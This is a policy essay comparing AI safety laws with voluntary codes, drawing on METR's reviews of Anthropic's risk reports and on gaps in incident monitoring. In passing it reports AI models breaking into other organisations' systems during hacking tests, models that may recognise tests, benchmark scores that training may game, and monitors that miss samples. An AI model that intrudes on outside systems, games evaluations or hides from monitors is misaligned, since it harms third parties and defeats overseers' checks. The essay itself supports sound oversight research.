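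*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no external party can verify its reports. The paper nevertheless finds only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later turns out to be false. That record helps only if something else, such as an accident or a whistleblower, reveals that the claim was false.

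Sometimes even the company doesn't have the evidence. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that misbehaved, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases. An inspector who arrived later might not have been able to reconstruct what happened in the other samples.

These points most strongly support laws that grant a right to look inside the company, such as the EU's power to examine models or the audits in Illinois. CSIS reports that California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition, so outsiders have no regular way to check developers' promises in either state. *Deviant Machines* finds that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside California's reporting duty, though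 it leaves the exact legal question to others.

### The argument for voluntary codes

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows how to test reliably for the most serious risks.
2. A statute would fix today's methods in law and soon be out of date.
3. Developers know their own models better than any official does.
4. Codes that developers can revise will therefore lead to better testing.

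The claim about immature methods is the best supported in either argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

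Loss of control is even harder to test for. Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to score well on them without making the models aligned.

Tests for AI risks are still immature, which is a good reason not to follow China's standard in writing a fixed pass mark into law. It is a much weaker reason to oppose duties to keep records, report accidents or admit evaluators, which don't require a mature test. Cotra thinks current talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that shared standards can develop. A legal duty to publish could help, although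 she expects companies to publish more on their own.

Both statutes and voluntary commitments go out of date. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the break-in at Hugging Face showed how little it covers accidents during testing. The White House pledge, for its first signatories, still compares new models with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Legislators can let an agency update the details of a law, as the EU has done with its compute threshold. Companies can revise their own frameworks faster than a parliament can amend a law, but according to Zhu's figures, they have mostly used this freedom to promise less.

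Developers have the most information about their models, but they don't always review it all. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

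Anthropic did all the searching itself, which supports the claim that developers are best placed to do the work. But it found the fourth incident only because an outsider had asked for the data. Anthropic had also gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Outside involvement also has risks, since the same evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

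The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that companies began inviting outside reviews of their risk assessments before any law required it. Anthropic published a risk assessment with a review by METR in October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as practice for possible future duties under the company's own policy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part.

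Legislators have mostly followed industry practice. CSIS finds that state bills close to what companies already did became law, while stricter ones failed. Voluntary arrangements therefore seem to be a good way to develop new methods, because a company can try one without waiting for a legislature. They are much less effective at getting unwilling companies to adopt those methods. Only four developers joined METR's pilot, and a developer with something to hide could have declined.

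### Whether the laws improved testing

No published study appears to compare the quality of the same developers' evaluations before and after the EU duties began in August 2025 or SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Existing studies usually measure how much companies document.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, lists flaws in existing model reports. For example, a report might describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models against a checklist that gives extra weight to safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. Some of the largest gaps concerned deception and child safety. However, a company can score well on this kind of checklist even if the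 tests it describes are poor.

The evidence from 2026 is thinner. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the leading companies report capability benchmarks consistently but leave most safety benchmarks blank. This suggests that reporting was still uneven, but much of the Index's data probably predates SB 53. The Index also uses a different measure from the 2025 studies, so the results can't be compared directly.

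There are clearer signs that the laws have changed paperwork. Anthropic described four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework between December 2025 and July 2026. Calvin calls that document a weaker alternative to the company's main safety framework and complains that it contains nothing binding on internal use. If he is right, SB 53 led Anthropic to write a second framework that is easier to follow, while the stricter promises stayed in the main one. Because SB 53 accepts existing system cards, a developer whose cards were already complete could comply without running any new tests.

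Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "merely" disclosure of intent and that adequate regulation would need verified compliance. The analysis appeared ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses the law's text rather than its results.

The parts of the law most likely to improve testing are also the hardest for outsiders to study, though regulators may already know whether testing has improved. The EU code's rules on external evaluators and testing time would be a real change for some companies, but the full reports go only to the AI Office. California's summaries of internal risk are also confidential.

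Researchers could still learn a good deal from public reports. They could take each developer's reports from early 2025 and late 2026, remove the dates, and have experts score the tests against one checklist, such as the one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They would also need to compare companies that the laws cover with companies like developer A in the United States, because rapid progress in AI would have changed testing even without the laws. With perhaps a dozen large developers in the world, the result would be rough but far better than the present evidence.

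### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks of the company's models in 186 pages. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, a risk whose rating the company raised from "very low" to "low". The argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company also lists limitations, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

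Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

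The review gave the public that last conclusion, which no one could have reached from Anthropic's public report. It also separated the company's conclusion from its reasons. This matters for later models because, if the risk is low only because a model's capabilities are limited, it can rise with the next release even if the safeguards stay the same.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. If Anthropic had overlooked another incident like the one from January, this kind of review would probably have missed it too.

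In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went deeper into a different risk, that AI could automate research and development. The evaluators received extensive non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic's February report, which rated this risk as very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

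Greater access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says could plausibly mean several things.

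Outsiders also have to trust METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Illinois's rule concerns financial interests, so it would not necessarily exclude an auditor with such ties. METR's repeated criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that it can be independent in practice, though outsiders cannot know whether a reviewer with weaker ties would have been harsher.

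The terms of access depend on the company. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or veto publication. METR reports that Anthropic did neither, and that the company's comments led only to small changes in wording and method. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic then announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis.

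Other companies could choose much weaker terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an arrangement in which the developer can block the findings but must tell the public the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a reluctant company to let evaluators in, and the public could at least notice that a report had been blocked. Under any of these agreements, though, METR can report that a model has probably crossed a warning threshold but cannot delay its release.
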